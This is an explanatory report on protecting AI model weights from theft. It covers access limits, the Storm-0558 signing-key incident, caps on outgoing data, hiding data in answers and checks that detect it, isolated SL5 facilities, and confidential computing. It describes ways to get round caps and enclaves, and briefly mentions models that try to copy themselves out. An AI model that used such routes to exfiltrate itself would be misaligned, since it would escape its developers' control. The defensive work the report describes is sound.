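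At SL3 nobody has persistent access, so people have to renew their permissions periodically. No outside service may have access to the weights. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND acknowledges may cause significant delays. RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Most people allowed at SL3 |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on the output | 100 |
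| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, have to approve each full copy of the file, even when one of the 20 requests it.

The imaginary lab's forty researchers would fit within the first two caps but exceed the third, because anyone who can fetch the weights file can copy it. The lab could let all forty run experiments through an interface with limited output, and allow only the few engineers who set up data centres to copy the file.

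Security guidance rarely gives such numbers. In a separate table of AI security controls, RAND tells organisations to restrict access to the weights by role and privilege but sets no limit on how many people may hold a role.

The caps were also one of the main points of disagreement among the experts RAND consulted. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's caps of 100 and 50 are looser than the first group wanted.

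The stricter camp worries because the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against the lab or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one person in a given year is 63 per cent in a group of 100, 39 per cent in a group of 50 and 18 per cent in a group of 20. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, but larger groups carry more risk at any fixed rate.

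The calculation leaves out how much each person could take. RAND argues that restricted interfaces greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. They are a good solution for the hundred people with limited output, if the limits hold. They help less with people who can copy the weights, so the stricter experts' case is strongest for that group.

Anyone judging a lab's figures for how many people can access its model weights should ask for a separate number for each kind of access. The figures should include administrators who can grant themselves access and cloud company employees who can reach the servers. A lab might truthfully say that 20 researchers can copy the weights while another 60 people could give themselves permission to do so.

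Google describes an approach called Zero Touch that shrinks these groups further. Staff have no direct access to the systems that run its services. Instead, they request changes through tools that make changes in predictable and controlled ways. A lab could build such a tool for copying weights to a new data centre, so that engineers could start an approved copy without being able to read the file. Google notes that the approach needs extensive automation and a reliable system for getting approval from several people.

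### When the rules allow the theft

Zero trust does not stop someone from misusing access they are supposed to have. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has the login and laptop of someone in human resources and can therefore open the employee database. Zero trust prevents that attacker from moving on to unrelated systems, and it may also detect behaviour that is unusual for the account.

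A patient researcher could avoid looking unusual by running a normal experiment every day and keeping a little more output than the work requires. The decision point would correctly approve each request, so to stop this kind of theft, the lab has to limit how much data anyone can take out of an approved session.

Colleagues may notice what software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At SL3, RAND wants staff with access to the weights to be screened extensively every six months, and all employees to be trained to report suspicions. The 40 per cent figure covers only cases that ended in a conviction, and colleagues may have noticed less about the people who got away with it.

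Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. RAND requires it at SL3 for any update to sensitive code, and warns that nobody should be able to bypass it, for instance by forcing a change through with a command or editing the files directly. The rule stops an insider acting alone, but two people working together can satisfy it.

Requiring two people to approve a change gives more protection when fewer people can approve. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance in any year of being dishonest or losing control of an account. If any two of the lab's forty researchers can approve a change, there is about a 6 per cent chance each year that at least two of them are dishonest or have lost control of their accounts. With only six approvers, the chance is about 0.15 per cent.

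These figures optimistically assume that the cases are unrelated. One flaw in the lab's laptops could expose several approvers at once, and a dishonest employee may recruit a friend. The lab can reduce these risks by drawing approvers from different teams and not letting people choose who reviews their requests. Approvers also need time to read what they sign, since a second approval given out of habit adds very little protection.

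### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

An attacker who controls the decision point, or the sign-on system it relies on, doesn't need to corrupt any of these people. After a user logs in, a sign-on system typically issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the user in without asking for a password. Anyone who steals the key can make a valid token in someone else's name.

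In 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government and to Operation Aurora, the attack that had led Google to redesign its security.

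Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it should not have worked for business or government email. But the software that checked the tokens did not properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys. The stolen key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to replace these keys automatically or alert staff when one was too old.

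The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft took place, and it lacked the logs to find out.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Poor practice at Microsoft explains why the theft was possible and why it went undetected. The amount of damage also depended on the design of central sign-on, because so many separate organisations relied on the same signing key.

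The case shows how zero trust can conflict with keeping layers independent. Zero trust works best when one system checks every request, because it can compare each one with the state of the device and the user's history. But if every layer relies on that system's decision, the layers provide only one independent defence, as they did at first in the imaginary lab.

Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the decision point's rules may make unapproved changes, and that a compromised decision point could let in devices it should refuse. They recommend configuring and monitoring the decision point carefully, logging every change to it and making those changes subject to audit. These measures make an attack harder to carry out and easier to discover, but they do not give the lab a second layer of defence.

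### Keeping the sign-on system from opening both layers

A lab can start by making its sign-on system harder to abuse. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a set of practices, each already in use at one or more of the major cloud companies. Five of them apply directly to a lab:

| Practice | What went wrong at Microsoft | What a lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| Record each token when issuing it | The email service accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. | Refuse any token without a matching record. |
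| Replace signing keys often and automatically | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023. | Replace keys every month and raise an alarm if one is overdue. |
| Limit what each key can sign for | One key covered all consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, business accounts too. | Use a separate signing key for access to the weights. |
| Tie each token to one session or request | Anyone who held a token could use it. | Make tokens useless on any other device. |
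| Keep signing keys in isolated systems | The key got out. | Use hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key. |

These measures would have helped against Storm-0558, which had a key but, as far as Microsoft could tell, had not broken into the identity system itself. They help less against an intruder who has broken into that system, because one with full control of it can add a record for a false token and have the isolated hardware sign it.

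The Board also recommends that all of a company's services use the same software library to check tokens. Microsoft used several, which made it harder to check tokens correctly everywhere and to fix the flaw. A lab can reconcile this recommendation with the advice to build independent layers from different software by using one library for everything behind the company sign-on, and separate software for the layer that has to keep working if the sign-on fails.

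That second layer needs administrators who have no power over the first. The lab can check this by listing everyone who can change the rules, replace a lost security key or restore a backup on each system, and confirming that no name appears on both lists. The lists should include emergency accounts, because these often bypass the normal checks. Rose and colleagues advise restricting the stored access rules to dedicated administrator accounts, partly because an attacker who reads the rules can learn whose login is worth stealing.

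The sign-on system must also be unable to release the decryption keys for the weights. The separate login for the lab's key server achieves this, as long as the key server ignores company tokens and checks the researcher's hardware key directly. RAND goes further at SL4, where protected hardware creates the decryption key and never releases it. At SL5 there must be no alternative way to retrieve a key, so nobody can obtain one by pretending to have lost it. A hardware failure can therefore make a copy of the weights permanently unreadable, so the lab needs another copy with its own key and equally strong protection.

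Finally, the most sensitive actions need an approval path that is separate from the company's sign-on system. If both approvers confirm requests through the company's chat system, whoever controls the sign-on system can log in as both of them and approve a request. The lab could instead give each approver a separate device that displays the request and signs it with a key stored inside. The key server would require signatures from two such devices before registering a new researcher or allowing a full copy. An intruder who had taken over the sign-on system could then neither obtain a decryption key nor register as a new user with the key server.

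These controls make outages more disruptive. Rose and colleagues warn that when a decision point goes down, people can lose access to everything behind it. With two separate systems, a failure in either one stops work on the weights. After the first bad outage, managers will be tempted to add a way to bypass the controls, much as Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after an outage in 2021. A lab can reduce this temptation by keeping a standby for each system, run by that system's own administrators, and by practising key replacement before an emergency requires it.

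## Limiting how much data can leave

An output-rate limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It restricts both a dishonest researcher and an intruder who controls the sign-on system. It suits model weights because they are far larger than most stolen data. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a list of company passwords could leave within a few hours, while the lab's 1-terabyte weights file would take 285 years.

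### Why a cap can hold after access control has failed

A cap on the rate of outgoing data applies to every request, honest or not. Access control depends on telling the two apart, so it can fail if an attacker steals a signing key or bribes an employee. If the only cable out of a server room carries at most a few hundred bits per second, even an attacker with every password in the company can't send data out any faster. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a strict enough limit could protect the weights even if attackers had completely taken over the servers that run the model.

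The essay sketches a data centre built to limit outgoing data. People, electricity and data cables come in through a single entrance in thick concrete walls. Splitters on the outgoing cable feed several meters, made by different manufacturing processes so that one backdoor cannot disable them all. Incoming data needs no limit, because customers' questions and software updates do not carry the weights out.

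A cap set in ordinary router software is weaker because the team that administers the router can raise it, so the cap depends on the same people as everything else that team runs. A cap also covers only the exits the lab knows about, and remote maintenance links, backups and even the timing of messages can carry data. Guards still have to stop people from walking out with a drive. An attacker who controls the servers could also run the model where it is, without any monitoring, until somebody notices. Redwood Research considers this less bad than losing the weights, but still serious.

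### Three ways to work with the weights

Under RAND's SL3, even authorised users cannot read the weights file directly. Access to every copy must go through at least one of three kinds of interface, though a lab's security team may reject some of them or add others.

The narrowest kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. A public service can work this way if it accepts text and returns only the model's answer. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests one function that runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output, and another that sends error signals back through the model and returns their effect on the input.

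Reviewers have to ask what someone could learn by calling a function millions of times. If a function returns a single weight, a user could call it repeatedly until they had the whole file. Ordinary answers can also reveal some of a model's weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface.

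Researchers who need to run their own code can upload it, with any data they like, to a server that lets the code read all the weights but caps how much output it returns. RAND gives the example of keeping the total below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. This arrangement fails if the cap is too high, if the lab sets it for each user without limiting the total, or if a thief needs much less than the full file.

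Engineers who need the most flexibility can work in an isolated room or network, where they may run any code and see unlimited output. The computers there have no outside connections, and their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled. Security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves, so people can take data out only by memorising it or writing it on paper. The weak point is the search at the door, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND expects it to become harder over time to ensure that nobody is carrying digital technology. Isolated rooms are also expensive and hard to scale.

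Many existing tools don't work with any of these interfaces. RAND notes in particular that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, gives users full access to the weights. A lab that adopts SL3 therefore has to rebuild some of its researchers' tools or move the work that uses them into an isolated room.

### How long a theft would take

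For the imaginary lab's model, a limit of 1 per cent a year is 10 GB. RAND's example of a server limited to 400 KB an hour stays within that, at about 3.5 GB a year. But RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher would need 83 years to send the whole file at that rate. An attacker who misused all 50 accounts could take 600 GB a year, sixty times the 1 per cent limit, and would have the full terabyte in 20 months.

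The thief may not need the full terabyte. The model's 500 billion weights take up 16 bits each, but models still work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, which reduces the file to 250 GB. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle any given word, so a quarter of the weights, or about 63 GB, might already be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. At a tenth, the 50 accounts could leak the model in two months, which is within the time an OC3 group has.

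More recent work suggests that thieves could shrink weights to less than a tenth of their original size. Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss if they spent computing power on repairing the model afterwards. Their most direct evidence is a model with 1.5 billion weights, which lost only 1.6 per cent on a standard knowledge test after roughly sixteenfold compression and some further training. The higher figures rest partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing what the repaired models can do. Still, a lab setting its cap today should check that the cap would protect weights compressed to a hundredth of their size as well as a tenth.

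The table shows how long each of RAND's example limits would delay a thief who used the whole allowance:

| Limit | Full file (1 TB) | A tenth (100 GB) | A hundredth (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour in total | 285 years | 29 years | 3 years |
| SL3: 1 per cent a year in total | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| SL3: 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
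| SL4: 5 per cent a year across all connections | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |

Slowing a theft gives defenders longer to notice it, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Brown and colleagues model the effect on detection by assuming a fixed chance p of detection each day, so that a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 per cent, a theft that takes 20 months has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. That rises to 55 per cent for two months and 94 per cent for six days. Compression therefore helps the thief, because sending less data takes less time and so lowers the chance of being caught.

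The quota of 1 GB a month is the figure that most needs revision. RAND justifies capped output partly by noting that a person cannot read more than about 100 bits per second. Someone reading at that speed for 160 hours a month would take in about 7 MB, and the quota is about 140 times that. To keep 50 accounts within 1 per cent a year, the lab would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month, enough for roughly three million words of text, though charts and images would use it up faster.

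A 17 MB limit would not be enough for every kind of research. Suppose each layer of the model passes on 16,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes each. A researcher copying a record of one layer's activity to their own machine would reach the limit after about 500 tokens. The analysis would have to run where the weights are stored, with only its conclusions leaving. The lab could arrange this for most projects, but its researchers could no longer freely look through raw data on their own machines.

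At 10 GB a year, copying the model to another data centre would take a century, so the lab will want an exception for approved copies. If the exception is a switch that lifts the cap on the network, an attacker who finds the switch can lift the cap too. It is safer to leave the cap in place and carry copies on encrypted drives, with the several approvals that RAND requires for each copy.

### A cap on everything, including the public service

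The SL3 cap applies only to interfaces that rely on it, so a public service with reviewed functions can send as much text as its customers request. At SL4, RAND extends the cap to every continuous connection out of the location that holds the weights, and wants hardware to enforce it, such as bandwidth-limited cables. RAND gives the example of a total yearly limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For the imaginary lab, that is 50 GB, or roughly 12 billion tokens at 4 bytes each.

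A large service would quickly use up a yearly allowance of 50 GB. Redwood Research cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day. That is more than 500 GB, so 50 GB would last a little over two hours. Even if one model produced only a tenth of those words, it would use up its allowance in about a day.

The answer depends on whether the 5 per cent limit applies to the whole lab or to each "protected setup". RAND allows several setups, each with its own copy of the weights, and a setup can be anything from a single machine to a whole data centre. The text applies the limits to each setup's connections, which suggests that each gets its own 5 per cent. A lab with twenty setups could then send out 1 TB a year. An attacker who controlled all twenty could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have all of it within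 a year, or in about five weeks if a tenth of the size is enough. With a thousand setups, the attacker could take the full file in a week.

No large public service can run within a cap that covers the whole lab, but separate caps for each setup give less protection with every setup the lab adds. A reasonable rule, based on the test for independent layers, is that the lab should apply one cap to all the setups that a single attacker could take over together. Twenty machines with the same administrators and software updates would share 50 GB a year. Sites that have nothing important in common could have 50 GB each, but few companies run their sites that way.

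### Sending fewer bits

A lab could also compress the model's answers before they leave. Redwood Research proposes placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both inside and outside the protected area. The strong model writes an answer inside. When the weak model would have predicted the next token, almost no data has to cross the boundary, because the copy outside can make the same prediction. Only tokens that the weak model predicts poorly take many bits to send. In a small experiment, this brought the average below 1 bit per token, compared with 32 bits for a token stored in 4 bytes.

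Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, got similar savings by asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the rewrite. This reduced the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size. At 1 bit per token, 50 GB holds 400 billion tokens, and the service that used up its allowance in a day could run for a month.

The same paper tests a more extreme method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model on the outside drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, the strong model answers each with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger one had solved, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, correcting 19 to 67 per cent on the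 easier tests and 7 to 36 per cent on the harder ones. Most of the gain therefore came from the small model revising its draft, and the ten bits are not yet a substitute for the strong model's full answer.

Whether compression can make a cap practical depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime. Redwood Research expects the total to be broadly comparable to the size of the model, at least for a lab's best one. If customers were going to generate far more tokens than the lab used in training, the lab would do better to spend more on training. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens of text for each weight, so the imaginary lab trains on 10 trillion tokens. If customers generate the same number, the answers fill 40 TB uncompressed, 1.25 TB at 1 bit per token, or 125 GB at an optimistic 0.1 bits. 125 GB is well below the size of the file but still more than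 a tenth of it, so even then the cap alone would not rule out a theft.

### Checking what the answers contain

An attacker cannot easily use all of the outgoing traffic, because customers would notice if their answers turned into strings of numbers. The attacker has to hide the data inside normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calculated that even 128 hidden bytes in each user session would add up to 128 GB a month, given a billion sessions a month. At that rate, a 0.64 TB model would leak in about five months.

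*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a check for data hidden in a model's answers. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token and then uses a random number to choose one. If the lab fixes the random numbers in advance, a second, isolated server can repeat the calculation and should produce nearly the same text, with a few mismatches caused by small rounding differences between chips. Anyone who hides data in an answer has to change some of the token choices, and the second server flags the changes that rounding cannot explain.

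In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent. For a 1 TB model and a service that sends about 1 TB a day, this lengthens a theft from one day to more than 200 days. Stealing only a tenth of the file would take 20 days, so the check works best together with compression and a cap. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab has to protect as carefully as the rest.

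RAND also suggests limiting how fast any one customer can draw answers, for example to 100 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 1 GB a month, so one account would need some 80 years to extract a one-terabyte weight file, but a thousand accounts would need only a month. The lab therefore has to look for unusual patterns across all its accounts together, as RAND recommends. It should also avoid returning the model's scores for every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per score, each step would send 200 KB instead of 4 bytes, and a single account could extract the file in 14 hours.

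These limits do not prevent the kind of distillation that US agencies described in their September 2026 advisory, because it copies a model's abilities through ordinary use of the service. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to only 4 GB. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals, so the weights are still worth stealing. To hinder distillation, a lab has to detect suspicious patterns of questions and block the accounts behind them. RAND includes this among its SL3 measures.

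### The dispute over rate limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

The two sides may have had different systems in mind. People on a research cluster mostly need to see results, which a cap of a few megabytes a month per person allows. Under such a cap, leaking even a hundredth of the imaginary lab's file would take at least a year. On a public service, legitimate traffic can exceed the size of the weights every few days, so a cap high enough for that traffic would also let the weights out. Small models are also hard to protect this way. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 5 GB at 4 bits per weight, and RAND concedes that rate limits may stop being workable if models of that kind become dangerous.

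For the difficult case of a public service, Redwood Research's essay gives a 25 per cent chance that upload limits would cheaply ensure that nobody can take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. It gives a 60 per cent chance that serious efforts to compress answers and restrict uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. The author had no security background and had not asked experts to review the essay, so these are informed guesses.

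New arguments for and against capping outgoing data have emerged since 2024. Better compression of weights makes any given cap less effective, while better compression of answers lets a lab set a lower one. At least one lab has adopted the idea in some form. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, again recommends limits on throughput in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, along with reviewed interfaces, and isolated networks for the most flexible access.

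The imaginary lab can therefore run its research in a separate data centre from its public service. All forty researchers work there through a server with capped output, and a device that a separate team administers limits the total to 10 GB a year. A dishonest researcher, who previously faced no independent layers, now faces one, the hardware cap. The server's software can count as a second layer if it also stops users from reading out the file and if different people build and run it.

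In the rented data centre, the cloud company controls the cables, so a cap on outgoing data there would not stop an attacker who has taken over the company. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised service might.

### Cutting the connection altogether

At SL5, RAND expects training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to move to a completely isolated network. Public services would run on special secure hardware. Data rarely leaves the isolated network, and only after several people have reviewed it. It is carried on encrypted media with a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the weights, which for the imaginary lab is 10 GB, or about two DVDs. The total may not exceed 50 GB a month.

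This is twelve times what the SL4 example allows for a 1 TB model. The higher limit is defensible only because people inspect each transfer, whereas data flows through an SL4 connection all day. The limit is also a fixed amount, so a lab with a smaller model should reduce it. Over a year, 50 GB a month adds up to 6 per cent of a 10 TB model but 60 per cent of a 1 TB model.

The SL5 Task Force has tried to turn this level into a design that a company could build. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is written for a lab that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a lab could more easily give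 up its internet connection.

The draft describes two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links that pass through devices from two suppliers. Weight Enclaves sit inside this network and hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and signed, and must fit within a single facility. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other.

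Hardware restricts how much data can pass from an enclave to the outer zone, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the limit. The enclave can send out the model's answers without the reasoning behind them, and software inside can combine many results into one. A powerful model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the outer zone would carry out.

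The draft covers people, buildings and supplies as well:

- Facilities follow parts of the rules for rooms in which the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, with double-door entrances and no wireless devices.
- Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each, and sensitive operations need two people.
- Data from outside waits in a separate area until software and human reviewers have checked it for hidden attacks, such as text designed to corrupt a model during training.
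- Chips have to protect the weights even from the computers they are installed in.

Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect hidden attacks in training data. They also have not set an enclave's bandwidth limit, which should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects. Their approach assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where this is not true. They mention models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures to later revisions of the draft.

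Limits on outgoing data may most hinder labs that train one model across several sites. During training, the chips repeatedly exchange updates, which contain about one number for each weight. For the imaginary lab's model, a full update is about 1 TB, and the chips normally exchange one at every step, thousands of times a day. At the SL4 rate of 50 GB a year, a single update would take 20 years to leave the building. The lab would therefore have to use the encrypted physical media that the draft prescribes for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites swapping drives once a day.

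Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained competitively that way. If it cannot, a lab at SL5 has to fit the power and chips for each training run into one facility. It could instead use long-distance encrypted links, if the evidence that Thiergart and colleagues have asked for shows that they are safe enough. Nevo concludes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. This would postpone the problem of training across sites until the rest of the design has been tested.

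## Keeping the weights encrypted while they are in use

The imaginary lab can keep its decryption keys away from the cloud company, but each rented machine needs a key whenever it loads the model, and the company controls those machines. Confidential computing lets a machine use the key without letting the company see it.

### Where ordinary encryption stops

At SL2, RAND requires at least 256-bit encryption for stored weights and forbids sending unencrypted weights over public channels. These rules protect the weights on a disk or a network but not while the model is running, because a chip needs the unencrypted numbers to calculate an answer. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but it is not yet fast enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

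The decrypted weights stay in the machine's memory for as long as the service runs. The operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that cloud companies use to divide one physical computer into several virtual ones. An administrator, or an intruder using an administrator's account, could copy the weights from memory without opening the encrypted file.

Confidential computing runs calculations inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system and the hypervisor. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, even though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

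### From start-up to answer

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the process works on two recent generations of NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the calculation in AI. Both generations need an Intel or AMD processor that has its own protected mode. Combined with the key server from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the steps are:

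1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks that NVIDIA signed its built-in software, blocks the host from reading its memory, and agrees on temporary keys with the virtual machine so that data between them travels encrypted.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation. The GPU produces one of its own.
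4. The enclave sends its attestation to the lab's key server, together with a newly made public key. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key for the weights so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
6. The GPU calculates the answer, and the enclave sends out the answer and nothing else.
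7. The hardware destroys the temporary keys when the virtual machine shuts down.

In the fourth step, the key server gives the key only to a particular version of a program, and no employee needs to have it. In the lab's earlier design, the server gave it to any of the forty researchers.

Attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, points out. If the lab approves a program with a flaw that leaks the contents of its memory, the program will pass the check every time.

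Speed is probably no longer a serious obstacle. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown from running the language model Qwen 3.5 in confidential mode on its Blackwell chips, though this is the manufacturer's own measurement of one model.

### RAND's three conditions

Confidential computing can serve many purposes, so RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights at SL4:

- The enclave has to withstand physical attacks.
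- The key that encrypts the weights has to come from inside the enclave and stay there.
- The enclave may run only signed code that the lab has specified and audited in advance. This code must be unable to output the weights or their key.

In 2024, no GPU met the first condition. NVIDIA has since encrypted more of the connections that an attacker could tap, which matters for models too large to fit on one chip. An H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, holds 80 GB, so the imaginary lab's 1 TB file would need at least 13. Hopper chips send data to each other unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt this traffic among up to eight chips. However, NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) listed its B200 chip only in a single-chip setup. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described encrypted links between chips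 as part of the standard setup.

The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as VentureBeat reported when NVIDIA announced it in January 2026. It has since gone into production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

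Encrypted links do not protect the weights inside the GPU, where they have to be readable. NVIDIA's threat model covers "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping a connection, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the H100, opening the chip's package to probe its memory would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That difficulty and risk may be enough to stop a criminal gang. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering wherever data is readable, and suggest that they could erase the data in response.

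Whether a system meets the second condition depends mostly on the lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the server that holds the key:

| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It is convenient and often recognises enclaves already. | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the lab's cloud account, can get the key. |
| A server that the lab controls elsewhere | The cloud company cannot change the rules for releasing the key. | The lab has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect the connection. |
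| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected hardware. | It is hard to build, and some enclaves have nowhere to store a key permanently. |

Only the third option meets RAND's condition. An enclave could avoid the storage problem by never shutting down and keeping the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut could then make that copy of the weights unreadable. SL3 does not require confidential computing, so a lab aiming for that level can reasonably choose the second option. Wherever the key server is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine has to decrypt the weights.

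If the lab trains the model on ordinary machines, readable copies of the weights exist before anyone encrypts them for use in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing the training machines as well as possible and destroying those copies afterwards, or training inside an enclave from the start. Their guide covers only running finished models, so it does not explain how to train inside an enclave.

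The third condition requires someone to audit everything inside the enclave. The lab's own program can be small, since it only loads and runs a model, and it can serve many models. The outside code that comes with it is harder to audit. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages.

Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell also relies on the processor's enclave for memory isolation and code verification, so the GPU cannot protect the weights if that enclave fails. They want GPUs that store their own keys, block the host's access by themselves and refuse to run unsigned code. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, takes this approach and does not rely on the processor at all.

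Signed code may still leak data, because an attacker who controls the host might combine permitted operations to extract it. A function that returns one weight at a time poses the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues found no defence against this in current products. They suggest that the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the lab could merge operations into larger units and check each unit for leaks.

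### What outsiders can check

NVIDIA keeps much of its design secret, so buyers have to trust a lot that they can't check. Gu and colleagues worked out parts of the design by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software. They also tried to read about four million locations on the chip from the host. Confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and public documents don't explain all of those values.

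Gu and colleagues also found that some messages between the virtual machine and the GPU have encrypted contents but readable labels. An attacker on the host could use the labels to follow what the GPU is doing, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some management commands. This does not reveal the weights. They could not assess the route that carries ordinary calculations, because NVIDIA has not published the software for it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

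### Cheap attacks on the memory

The most serious recent attacks target the processor's memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Because current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way each time, they could recover secret keys from the resulting patterns.

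Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. In RAND's terms, equipment that only OC3 and above could afford is now within OC1's budget, although the attacker still needs some skill and physical access to a suitable server. SecurityWeek explains that two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type in current servers.

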